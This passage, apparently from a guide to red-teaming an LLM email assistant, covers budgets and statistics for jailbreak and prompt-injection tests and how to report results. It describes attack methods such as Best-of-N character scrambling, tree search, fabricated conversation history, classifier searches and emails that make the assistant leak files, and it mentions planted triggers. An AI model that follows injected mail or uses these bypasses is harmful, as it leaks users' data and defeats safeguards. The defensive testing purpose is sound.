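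Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. Thezvi notes that the assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety rules. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired say the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessment teams and sets different terms for each organisation.

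Some of these critics have a stake, since OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and the parent company of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI over copyright. But OpenAI itself says in a footnote that the METR project's scope is "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October. That proposal called for access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying the same questions would have. OpenAI says it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and calls this a first phase. Thezvi thinks all four choices are good and welcomes the projects as a start.

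The assessors in both companies' programmes are not fully independent, because the developers choose who assesses them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its assessments, but METR relies on developers for access and free use of their models. Goodfire's case is less clear-cut, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers and thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work.

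Even so, these terms give outsiders evidence that no number of queries could supply, such as records of what a training process rewarded. A customer can use the published reports but can't choose the questions they address. If the company with the email assistant rented its model from OpenAI, it would learn something about the model's tendencies from the reports. But the announced projects concern behaviour that arises in training and don't mention deliberately planted triggers, so for objective C the company would still have to ask the developer about triggers.

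## Spending the budget and revising the scope

Suppose the company hires two testers for 10 working days, and the developer allows them 2,000 queries a day to the rented model. That gives them 20 person-days and 20,000 queries for three objectives. Their 10 days are half the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice sets for most model evaluations.

### Which limits bind

| Limit | Attacks it restricts most | Reason |
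|---|---|---|
| Tester hours | Manual attacks, and automated attacks that report many successes | People have to write the attacks or check the results |
| Rate limits | Repeated sampling, evolutionary search, searches that get one bit per query, multi-turn attacks | Each goal takes hundreds of queries or more, or each attempt takes several |
| Money | Refinement by an attacker model, tree search, reinforcement learning | The team pays for an attacker model and a judge as well as the target |
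| Account bans | Searches against a classifier | Most attempts leave a flag |
| Model updates | Long searches, and comparisons between versions of the system | Results from before and after an update don't belong together |

An inexpensive attack can still take too long to run. The 660,000-query search that Davies and colleagues ran against Anthropic's classifiers would take the company's testers 330 days.

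Multi-turn attacks use up the daily allowance faster. Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, point out that Crescendo, which opens with harmless questions and escalates, needs several calls in a row. At five messages per conversation, the testers would get 400 attempts a day instead of 2,000. The ContextualJailbreak attack avoids the extra calls by inventing the earlier conversation and sending it all in one call. An API customer can do that, but an employee typing into the company's assistant probably can't, because the company's software keeps the history.

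The testers can watch for model updates by sending the same 20 control prompts every morning, which uses 1% of the day's queries. If the model refuses 2 of them on Monday and 15 on Thursday, something has changed, and the team should not pool the two days' results.

### How success grows with attempts

If each try independently has the same chance p of success, the chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1%, that is about 10% after 10 tries and 63% after 100.

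Measured results usually grow more slowly than the formula predicts from the success rate of a single attempt. The table compares the two for prompt injection against Anthropic's Claude models.

| Model and setting | One attempt | Several attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong injections | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, strong injections | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
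| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, general injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, general injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the rest from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models.

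The gap arises because some goals are much easier to break than others. Suppose half the goals on a list break on 2% of tries and the other half never break. The average is still 1% per try, but 100 tries will break about 43% of the goals, instead of the 63% expected if every goal broke on 1% of tries. No number of tries will break more than half.

Attacks on newer models succeed less often on the first attempt, but repetition still helps the attacker. Success against Opus 5 rose about tenfold between one attempt and 15. On the same benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The setting also matters. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios.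 These are mostly the developer's own results, and a team testing a mail assistant can't assume that the coding or browser result applies to it.

For objective A, the outsider can send 50 emails. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded on 3.77% of attempts to plant instructions in material that GPT-5.6 Sol was processing. If each email independently had a 3.77% chance of success, there would be an 85% chance that at least one succeeded. The real figure is probably lower, because emails aimed at one mailbox resemble each other. The TechRepublic article also warns that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in a live product.

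### Best-of-N and its forecasts

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) showed how effective repetition alone could be. The program takes a forbidden request, randomly scrambles letters, changes capitals and alters characters, then sends the result. It repeats this with new random changes until it gets a harmful reply or has sent N prompts. It doesn't use the replies to improve later prompts.

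With up to 10,000 samples for each of 159 requests, the method succeeded on 89% of them against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024. With 100 samples per request, it succeeded on 41% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single plain request worked 0.6% of the time.

Success followed a power law, −ln(success rate) = a × N^(−b), where N is the number of samples and a and b are constants fitted to each model. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate was 41% at 100 samples and 78% at 10,000, which gives b ≈ 0.28. A curve through those two points predicts 62% at 1,000 samples, whereas treating the tries as identical and independent would predict over 99%.

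Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 samples to forecast success rates at higher budgets, up to 10,000 samples for text, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. When they re-sent text prompts that had worked, the prompts produced harmful replies only about 30% of the time on average. A team that finds a successful prompt should therefore re-send it several times and record how often it works.

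*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains the curve by giving each goal its own chance of success and fitting a distribution to those chances. If an attack has left a share U of the goals unbroken after n tries each, the share left after N tries is about U × (n/N)^α, where α comes from the fit. For example, if 100 tries per goal leave 60% unbroken and α is 0.3 (invented numbers), 1,000 tries would leave about 60% × 0.1^0.3 = 30%, so the attack would have broken about 70%.

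Feng and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. Their forecasts of attack success over 1,000 tries, based on 100 tries, had an average error of 1.66 points. A simpler method, which estimates each goal's rate separately and applies the independent-tries formula, had an error of 12.04. It assumes that a goal with no success in 100 tries will never succeed. They also found that the best attack can change with the budget. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random character changes did worse than a trained attacker on the first try but had overtaken it by the 15th.

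Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law, arguing that the exponent drifts as the number of tries N grows. Biroli's own model predicted results at 10,000 tries from 100 or fewer, but the tests used open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the tests also added noise to the models' internal representation of the input, which requires access to the weights. Neither forecasting study covers a leading 2026 model. A team can reasonably use a pilot to forecast results for a few times as many tries, but should be much more cautious about extrapolating a hundredfold. It can't extrapolate from a pilot with no successes.

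### Counting tries properly

Defences often look stronger when developers report the share of tries stopped rather than the share of goals protected. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tested SAGE, a defence that makes the model judge each request before answering it. On one open model, SAGE stopped 99.8% of tries, but an attacker with 100 tries per goal still broke 12 of 100 goals. A separate classifier stopped fewer tries, 95.6%, but the attacker broke only 10 goals. The roughly 440 tries the classifier let through were all on those 10 goals, an average of about 44 per goal.

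Repeated attempts also have to differ from one another. In an early version of their experiment, Zhang and colleagues sent the same prompt each time to a model set to always pick the most likely token, so their 100 tries amounted to one. To check for this, they recommend dividing the number of distinct replies by the number of tries, which gave 0.97 to 1.00 in their corrected runs.

How a team words a request can matter more than how many times the team repeats it. Against SAGE on Llama-3.1-8B, 100 tries per goal with randomly altered characters succeeded on 3 of 100 goals. Disguising the request as a code-completion task succeeded on 67 goals with the same number of tries, although a single try succeeded less than 5% of the time. Only 24 of those 67 successes produced operationally useful details.

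### What automation changes

Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe an AI agent built by their security firm, Dreadnode. An operator states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses attacks, writes the scripts, runs them and scores the replies. In about three hours, the agent ran 674 attacks (7,727 trials) against Meta's Llama Scout on 68 goals, and the operator wrote no code.

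If each trial used one query, the company's testers would need almost four days to send all the queries. So although automation saves the testers time on scripts, the rate limit then determines the schedule.

The reported 85% success rate needs checking. It matches 573 "findings" out of 674 attacks, but the judge classified only 401 attacks (59.5%) as jailbreaks and another 20 as partial successes. The remaining 152 findings equal the number rated low severity, so the 85% probably includes some refusals. The same model also wrote the attacks and judged the replies.

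Checking 573 findings at five minutes each would also take both testers three full days. CSET's review of red-teaming tools found that more than half used AI to score replies and none had explicit support for human scoring, so the team has to schedule time for human checks itself.

Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* gives other reasons for caution. Llama Scout is a mid-size open model from April 2025. The agent sometimes refused to build attacks because it judged the operator's goal harmful. Dreadnode has not formally compared the agent with expert testers, and Dheekonda says skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, new combinations of flaws and context-dependent social engineering. Dheekonda and colleagues also say a full assessment would take days.

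Mulla and colleagues (2025), cited by Dheekonda and colleagues, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 participants on 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, though the participants who automated may have been more skilled.

### What a larger budget buys

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues varied the number of attempts, using 50 harmful goals. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as a success.

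| Target | Broken within 10 attempts | Within 50 | Within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 40% | 74% | 90% |

They conclude that most gains come early and that large budgets are often inefficient. That fits the results for the three weaker models. Against gpt-oss-120B, the first 10 attempts per goal broke 20 goals, an average of at most 25 attempts for each goal broken. The last 50 attempts per goal broke eight more, an average of up to 81 attempts each. The later attempts were less efficient, but an owner who wants to know whether anyone can break the system would still want to find those eight. The share of goals with a fully harmful reply (a score of 5) also rose from 46% to 72% over those last 50 attempts.

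A team that compares attacks by success rate alone can also choose the wrong tool. *AgenticRed* (2026) reports two automatically designed attack systems that succeeded on 44% and 48% of goals with Claude Haiku 4.5. The first used 53 queries per success and the second used 736. At 2,000 queries a day, the first would produce about 38 successes a day and the second fewer than three.

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) includes failed goals when it averages the number of attempts per goal. It fixes a budget, five attempts per goal in its main tests, and counts a failed goal as using all five. If a method breaks three goals, on attempts 1, 2 and 4, and fails on a fourth goal, its average is (1 + 2 + 4 + 5) / 4 = 3 attempts.

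### Planning the company's ten days

The testers have a list of 50 forbidden requests for objective B, getting forbidden content past the safety classifiers. At 2,000 queries a day, the main options use the budget as follows.

| Attack | Queries, at most | Days |
|---|---|---|
| One persuasion attempt per request | 50 | 0.03 |
| Tree search, 24 prompts per request | 1,200 | 0.6 |
| PAIR, 96 prompts per request | 4,800 | 2.4 |
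| Best-of-N, 100 samples per request | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| Best-of-N, 10,000 samples per request | 500,000 | 250 |
| One GCG suffix, 256,000 evaluations | 256,000 | 128 |

GCG can't run on the rented model anyway, but the figure shows why any search of that size is out of the question.

The testers also have to decide how many requests to spread their queries across. Suppose five of the 50 requests succeed on 2% of tries and the others never do. If the testers divide 1,200 queries evenly among all 50, each request gets 24 tries, and the chance of at least one success is 91%. If they divide the queries among five randomly chosen requests, each gets 240 tries, but the chance falls to 42% because the testers will often miss all five requests that can succeed. When one success would confirm the claim, it usually makes sense to start by trying many requests.

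The testers therefore plan a pilot for days 1 to 3. They spend day 1 checking the test copy, including the block on outgoing mail, and agreeing on how to judge replies. On days 2 and 3, one tester works on objective A, the outsider's email, and the other works on B. They continue both on days 4 to 6. On days 7 to 9, they work on objective C, the hidden trigger, using 5,000 queries to try a list of possible phrases. They write up the results on day 10.

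### The review on day 3

After the pilot, the team makes a decision about each objective.

| Decision | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Stop | The result has settled the claim, and more attempts wouldn't change it |
| Deepen | Attempts still teach the team something, and the remaining budget could settle the claim |
| Ask for more access | The team can't tell two explanations apart with the access it has |
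| Narrow the claim | The team can test only part of the claim, and the owner needs that part |
| Drop | No access or time that the team could get would settle the claim |

These day 3 results are all invented. For A, the tester developed an email on a rebuilt assistant and sent it to the test copy ten times, and the marked file reached the outside mailbox three times. For B, persuasion and tree search produced no confirmed successes on the 50 requests, and most replies were the same block notice, word for word. For C, the team has sent no queries, since a clean run couldn't rule out a trigger.

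The team should stop testing **Objective A**, because one success within 50 emails confirms the claim. At a success rate of three in ten, an outsider who sent five emails would have an 83% chance of getting the file, if the sends were independent. The team should tell the owner that day, because the live assistant probably has the same weakness. One tester then spends day 4 finding out which components the leak depends on.

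For objective B, the identical notices suggest that the pilot mostly tested a filter. Even if the 50 requests were a random sample of all forbidden requests, zero successes would be compatible with these attacks working on up to about 6% of them. The team decides to test this objective in more depth and asks the company to let it switch off the input classifier in the test copy and read the classifier's scores.

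The revised scope replaces the claim in **Objective C** with a narrower one, that the mail tool sends nothing to an outside address, whatever the model writes. The success of Objective A has already disproved this for the current mail tool, so the company first has to add a block.

The team puts its requests to the owner that evening, each with a deadline and a fallback:

- The classifier switch and scores by the morning of day 5. If they are late, the testers spend more queries on the ten requests that came closest.
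- A rule in the test copy's mail tool that refuses outside recipients, apart from the team's own test mailbox when the rule is off, by the morning of day 7. If it is late, the team reports A without testing a fix.
- Written agreement to the new wording of C, and a letter asking the developer for any scans of the model and its training records. The answer may come after the test ends.

| Days | Original plan | Revised plan |
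|---|---|---|
| 4 | A and B | One tester traces the cause of A; the other prepares the classifier tests |
| 5–6 | A and B | Both testers on B |
| 7 | C: phrase list | Direct commands to the mail tool with the new rule on, then A's email again |
| 8–9 | C: phrase list | B: finished prompts against the complete assistant, with an expert judging the replies |
| 10 | Writing up | Writing up |

The rate limit also matters less under the revised plan, because it applies only to the developer's model. The company runs its own classifier and mail tool, so the testers can query both as fast as the machines allow. At 50 evaluations a second, a search of the classifier with 256,000 evaluations would take less than an hour and a half. The testers then use the 2,000 daily queries the developer allows only to check whether the model still interprets the resulting prompts correctly.

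A shorter review at the end of day 7 leaves time for one more change. If B still has no success with the company's classifier off, the model or the developer's output classifier is blocking the attacks. The team can't tell which in three days, so it would narrow B to a claim about the complete assistant and the attacks it tried.

### Signs that the plan is failing

An owner who sees early results often asks for more testing. Suppose that on day 5 the company wants the team to test the assistant's calendar as well. If the list of components grows but the end date stays the same, each objective gets fewer hours. The team should ask which existing item the calendar replaces, or how many days the company will add.

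Another mistake is to keep working on the objective where success came first. By day 6, a team might have written 12 versions of the email that leaks the file and done almost no work on B. The team can spot this by logging queries and hours per objective, or by noticing a run of new findings that share one cause.

Automated schedulers can make the same mistake, because they favour whatever works. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) tested programs that learn from each result which jailbreak to try next. With the 60 best jailbreaks removed, these programs succeeded about 50% of the time across 15 target models, compared with about 20% for random choice. Such a program is useful within one objective, but across several it would keep sending queries to A, so the team should give each objective its own budget.

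Teams can also mistake a filter for a robust model. Signs of a filter include identical replies and an attack success rate that jumps when the team turns one component off. VentureBeat reported that single attacks on Opus 4.8 as a coding agent succeeded 7.03% of the time without Anthropic's safeguards and 2.09% with them. A company that tested only the protected version and then used the model without those safeguards would face more than three times the success rate it had measured.

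## Reporting what the test showed

On day 10 the company's testers have to turn their logs into findings that the owner can act on. How strong a conclusion each result supports depends mostly on whether the attack worked and how much access the team had for it.

### Four outcomes

| Access | The attack worked | The attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | An outsider with the same access can do it | The attacks that the team tried didn't work, and little follows about others |
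| White-box | The flaw exists, but an outsider may or may not be able to reach it | The strongest assurance that testing can give, limited by the attacks used |

A black-box success needs the least interpretation because anyone with an ordinary account could send the same inputs, provided the testers' account was ordinary too. The government testers who attacked OpenAI's safeguards were exempt from bans, so their successes don't show that a customer would have got as far. A success that the team can reproduce also shows that the model can produce the harmful output, a possibility that clean runs can't rule out. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean test looks almost the same whether a model can't produce a harmful output at all or produces it very rarely.

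When a black-box attack fails, the result is mainly evidence about the attack. GPT-5 Mini, for example, resisted a standard injection template every time, but an adaptive search succeeded against it. Results also depend on the testers' instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that changing the kind of risk named in the instructions affected the results about as much as changing the target model. A team may therefore find few harms of one kind because it wasn't told to look for them.

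After a white-box attack succeeds, the team still has to find out whether an outsider could exploit the flaw. For example, a suffix that gets past the company's input classifier proves a flaw in the classifier, but it shows a flaw in the assistant only if it also works on the complete system.

If a team with white-box access fails to break a model, that is the strongest evidence of robustness a red-team test can give, because the team could try every kind of attack. But this holds only if the team used that access fully. A team that ran only gradient attacks skipped the black-box methods that often do better against text.

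### When the team finds nothing

After 300 independent trials without a failure, as in the earlier example of ordinary mail, the team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If a test of another size also has no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a close estimate of this upper bound. Kaur credits the shortcut to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published it in 1983. For 520 trials without a failure, the exact bound is 0.57%.

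Such a bound is less reassuring the rarer the harm is. If a model shows no failures on 520 prompts, the odds that its failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% increase by a factor of about 14. The odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% increase by a factor of only 1.3. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass a 520-prompt test 59% of the time.

The bound assumes that the trials are independent. If a team writes 20 prompts and makes 25 variants of each, variants of the same prompt will tend to pass or fail together. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the standard correction that Kaur uses gives the 500 variants an effective sample size of about 147.

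The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the trials, and an attacker doesn't draw inputs that way. If one wording in a million extracts the file, 300 random wordings will almost certainly miss it, while an attacker who gets useful feedback can work towards it. Kaur notes that without some assumption linking the test inputs to real ones, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the real failure rate.

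Kaur counts an expert's whole search as one trial, even if the expert sends 100 prompts and adjusts each one based on the last reply. A second trial would mean starting from scratch with a different tester or random seed.

To judge how strongly one failed search suggests that a system is acceptable, the team needs to know how often the same procedure succeeds against systems that have the flaw and against acceptable ones. Suppose it succeeds against 90% of flawed systems and 10% of acceptable ones (illustrative figures from Kaur). One failed search then shifts the odds towards "acceptable" by 0.9 / 0.1, a factor of 9. If it instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, the factor is 0.15 / 0.1, or 1.5. The company could estimate the first rate by planting weaknesses in spare copies of the assistant and counting how many a tester finds without being told about them.

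### What the percentage counts

On days 8 and 9 the team tries its finished prompts for objective B, getting forbidden content past the safety classifiers. Suppose, using invented counts, that it sends ten prompts for each of the 50 forbidden requests, 500 in all. The system blocks 200 and the model replies to the other 300, often with a refusal. A judge model classifies 60 replies as harmful, on 20 different requests. Two more judge models also classify 30 of those as harmful, on 12 requests. An expert reads all 60 and finds 10 usable, on five requests.

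| Denominator | One judge model | Three judge models agree | Expert finds the reply usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 attempts | 12% | 6% | 2% |
| The 300 attempts that got a reply | 20% | 10% | 3.3% |
| The 50 requests, counting any success | 40% | 24% | 10% |

The team could therefore report an attack success rate of 2% or 40% without changing anything about the assistant. The first row shows how often a single attempt works, and the third is closer to what a persistent employee would achieve. The second row leaves out blocked attempts, so it describes the model behind the filters and is the wrong measure for objective B, which is about getting past them.

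Published definitions of the attack success rate differ in the same way. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, define it as successes divided by attempts, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that in practice published rates give the share of goals achieved. They describe a comparison in which a method that varies the model's sampling settings scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. The first method could pick the best of 392 replies per request, while GCG had one.

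Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though with a different judge. A team that counts an attack as successful when any one of many attempts works should therefore also report the success rate of plain requests over the same number of attempts.

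The list of requests also needs checking. In that earlier study, the prompts meant to break providers' rules on adult content included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which few providers would forbid.

### How far to trust the judge

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models and scored the results by three rules. One attack translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, 62.7% when a trained classifier judged the replies, and 2.7% when a language model checked whether they were specific and convincing. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 replies the researchers reviewed only translated the request back into English.

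Even a judge that reads for content makes mistakes, and different judges make different ones. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, checked four judges against human labels on 596 replies. For every 100 replies that people had labelled harmful, a classifier built for the task flagged about 117 in total, including some harmless ones. Three general models given a short instruction flagged about 80, 19 and 7. These models were small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so a leading model would probably do better. Adding a one-sentence refusal to the start of a harmful reply reversed between 39% and 88% of the three general models' correct verdicts.

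Such errors can make two equally safe systems appear to differ. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on both systems actually succeed half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. The measured success rates are nevertheless 46% for one and 60% for the other, because the judge misses more harmful replies from the first and wrongly flags more harmless ones from the second.

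Gao recommends measuring a judge's errors on a sample that people have labelled and correcting the reported rate for false alarms. In the invented example, the expert's reading of the 60 flagged replies corrects for false alarms but doesn't catch usable replies the judge missed. Suppose the expert also reads 40 of the other 240 replies, chosen at random, and finds none usable. The 240 could still include up to about 15 usable replies, more than the ten the team has confirmed. If the budget allows, the expert should read more of them. Franco's study had the opposite problem of false alarms, since its panel rejected most of PAIR's apparent successes on Opus 4.8.

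### Getting past a safeguard and getting something usable

An attacker who gets past the safeguards may still receive a poor answer, because disguising a request can also make it harder for the model to answer well. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a study from Anthropic, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by asking Claude models harmless biology questions from five multiple-choice benchmarks, first plainly and then inside each of 28 jailbreaks. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

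| | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking effort |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the plain score lost | 33.1% | 7.7% |
| Mostly recall of facts (WMDP Bio), plain and jailbroken | 82.2% and 55.1% | 89.9% and 87.8% |
| Mostly reasoning (GPQA Diamond), plain and jailbroken | 64.6% and 39.1% | 92.4% and 87.3% |
| Planning DNA cloning (CloningScenarios), plain and jailbroken | 57.6% and 39.7% | 97.0% and 73.2% |

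The stronger model's score fell much less, partly because it could decode disguised prompts that the weaker one could not. Scores generally fell more on reasoning tasks than on recall tasks. In a preliminary test with nine jailbreaks, an agent doing multi-step biology tasks lost 40% of its score on average. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the attack that Davies and colleagues built from one-bit feedback, lowered the score of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort by only 2% on the multiple-choice questions. It also got between 92% and 100% of a set of harmful prompts past the classifiers on three protected models.

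Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a strong model less capable. They tested only one family of models, using harmless questions in place of harmful ones, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past current classifiers. They also cite an earlier study of weaker models by Nikolić and colleagues (2025), in which PAIR and TAP reduced the target's ability on the tasks by more than 90%. The company's testers used tree search, so they can't assume either that their jailbroken replies are good or that they are useless.

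They can measure the loss with queries alone by copying the design. They could ask the assistant 50 harmless coding questions plainly, ask them again inside the attack wording that worked, and compare the number of correct answers. With a helpful-only model, they could grade the forbidden answers directly. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes scoring each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the unprotected model's help the attacker recovered, so a bypass that yields nothing useful scores 0.

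### What the report must state

| Item | What the team writes down |
|---|---|
| Claim | The exact wording tested, and any change to it during the test |
| Components | Which were in scope, which the team switched off, and which it never reached |
| Access | What each query returned, and any privilege an attacker would lack, such as a ban exemption |
| Information | Documents, source code and scores the testers saw, and the instructions they received |
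| Time | Working days, number of testers and their skills |
| Query budget | Queries allowed and used, and the number of attempts per goal |
| Attack families | Those tried and those not tried, with the reason for each omission |
| Judging rule | What counts as a success, who or what decides, the denominator, and the judge's known errors |
| Model version | Model name, settings and dates, and the results of the daily control prompts |

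*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* calls a success rate reported without the instructions given to testers "uninterpretable". A team that can't publish the exact wording of its instructions can still describe the kind of harm it asked testers to look for.

For a clean result, Kaur asks for the exact number of trials, what counts as one trial, and the procedure's success rate against a system known to have the flaw. Developers rarely publish that much. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for developers' tests of chemical and biological risk, has 28 criteria, each with a minimum and a full version. A company testing a mail assistant doesn't need to meet the whole standard, but it can also state which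 items its report meets only in part.

The findings also need an expiry condition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding and that the finding lapse when one of them stops being true. The company would have reason to test again after a new model version, a retrained classifier or a change to the mail tool's permissions.

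### Specimen findings

The details below are invented and follow the team's revised plan from day 3. A real report would put the dates, the model version and the control results above all three.

> **Objective A was confirmed.** An outsider who knows one employee's address can make the assistant send out a private file. One email did this in 3 of 10 sends to the test copy (95% confidence interval: 7% to 65%). The tester could only send mail, and developed the email using a rebuilt version of the assistant. The leak is possible only because the model follows instructions in incoming mail and the mail tool accepts any recipient. The team did not test the live system, whose mail filter might stop the email, and did not try instructions hidden in images or shared files.

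> **The test confirmed objective B, with a limit.** Through an ordinary employee account, 10 of 500 attempts produced forbidden content that an expert judged usable, on 5 of 50 requests. Blocked attempts count as failures. The expert read all 60 replies that a judge model flagged and 40 of the other 240. The testers developed the prompts using the company's classifier scores, which employees can't see. An employee who obtained these prompts could use them, but the test does not show that an employee could have written them. The team tried persuasion, tree search and a search on the classifier's score, but not conversations over several turns or requests placed in files.

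> **The team did not test Objective C.** It had no access to the rented model's weights or training records, so it cannot say whether the model carries a planted trigger. The developer has not yet answered the company's request for scans. The team tested a narrower claim, that the mail tool sends nothing to an outside address, whatever the model writes. With the company's new rule on, the tool refused all 400 commands sent directly to it, covering 40 address formats, and the team found no way around the rule in its code. A trigger could still leak a file by another route, such as a link on the employee's screen.

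The 400 refusals don't justify an upper bound of 0.75%, because the testers chose the address formats themselves and the commands aren't a random sample of what a model might write. The finding rests mainly on the code, which a second engineer can read and check.
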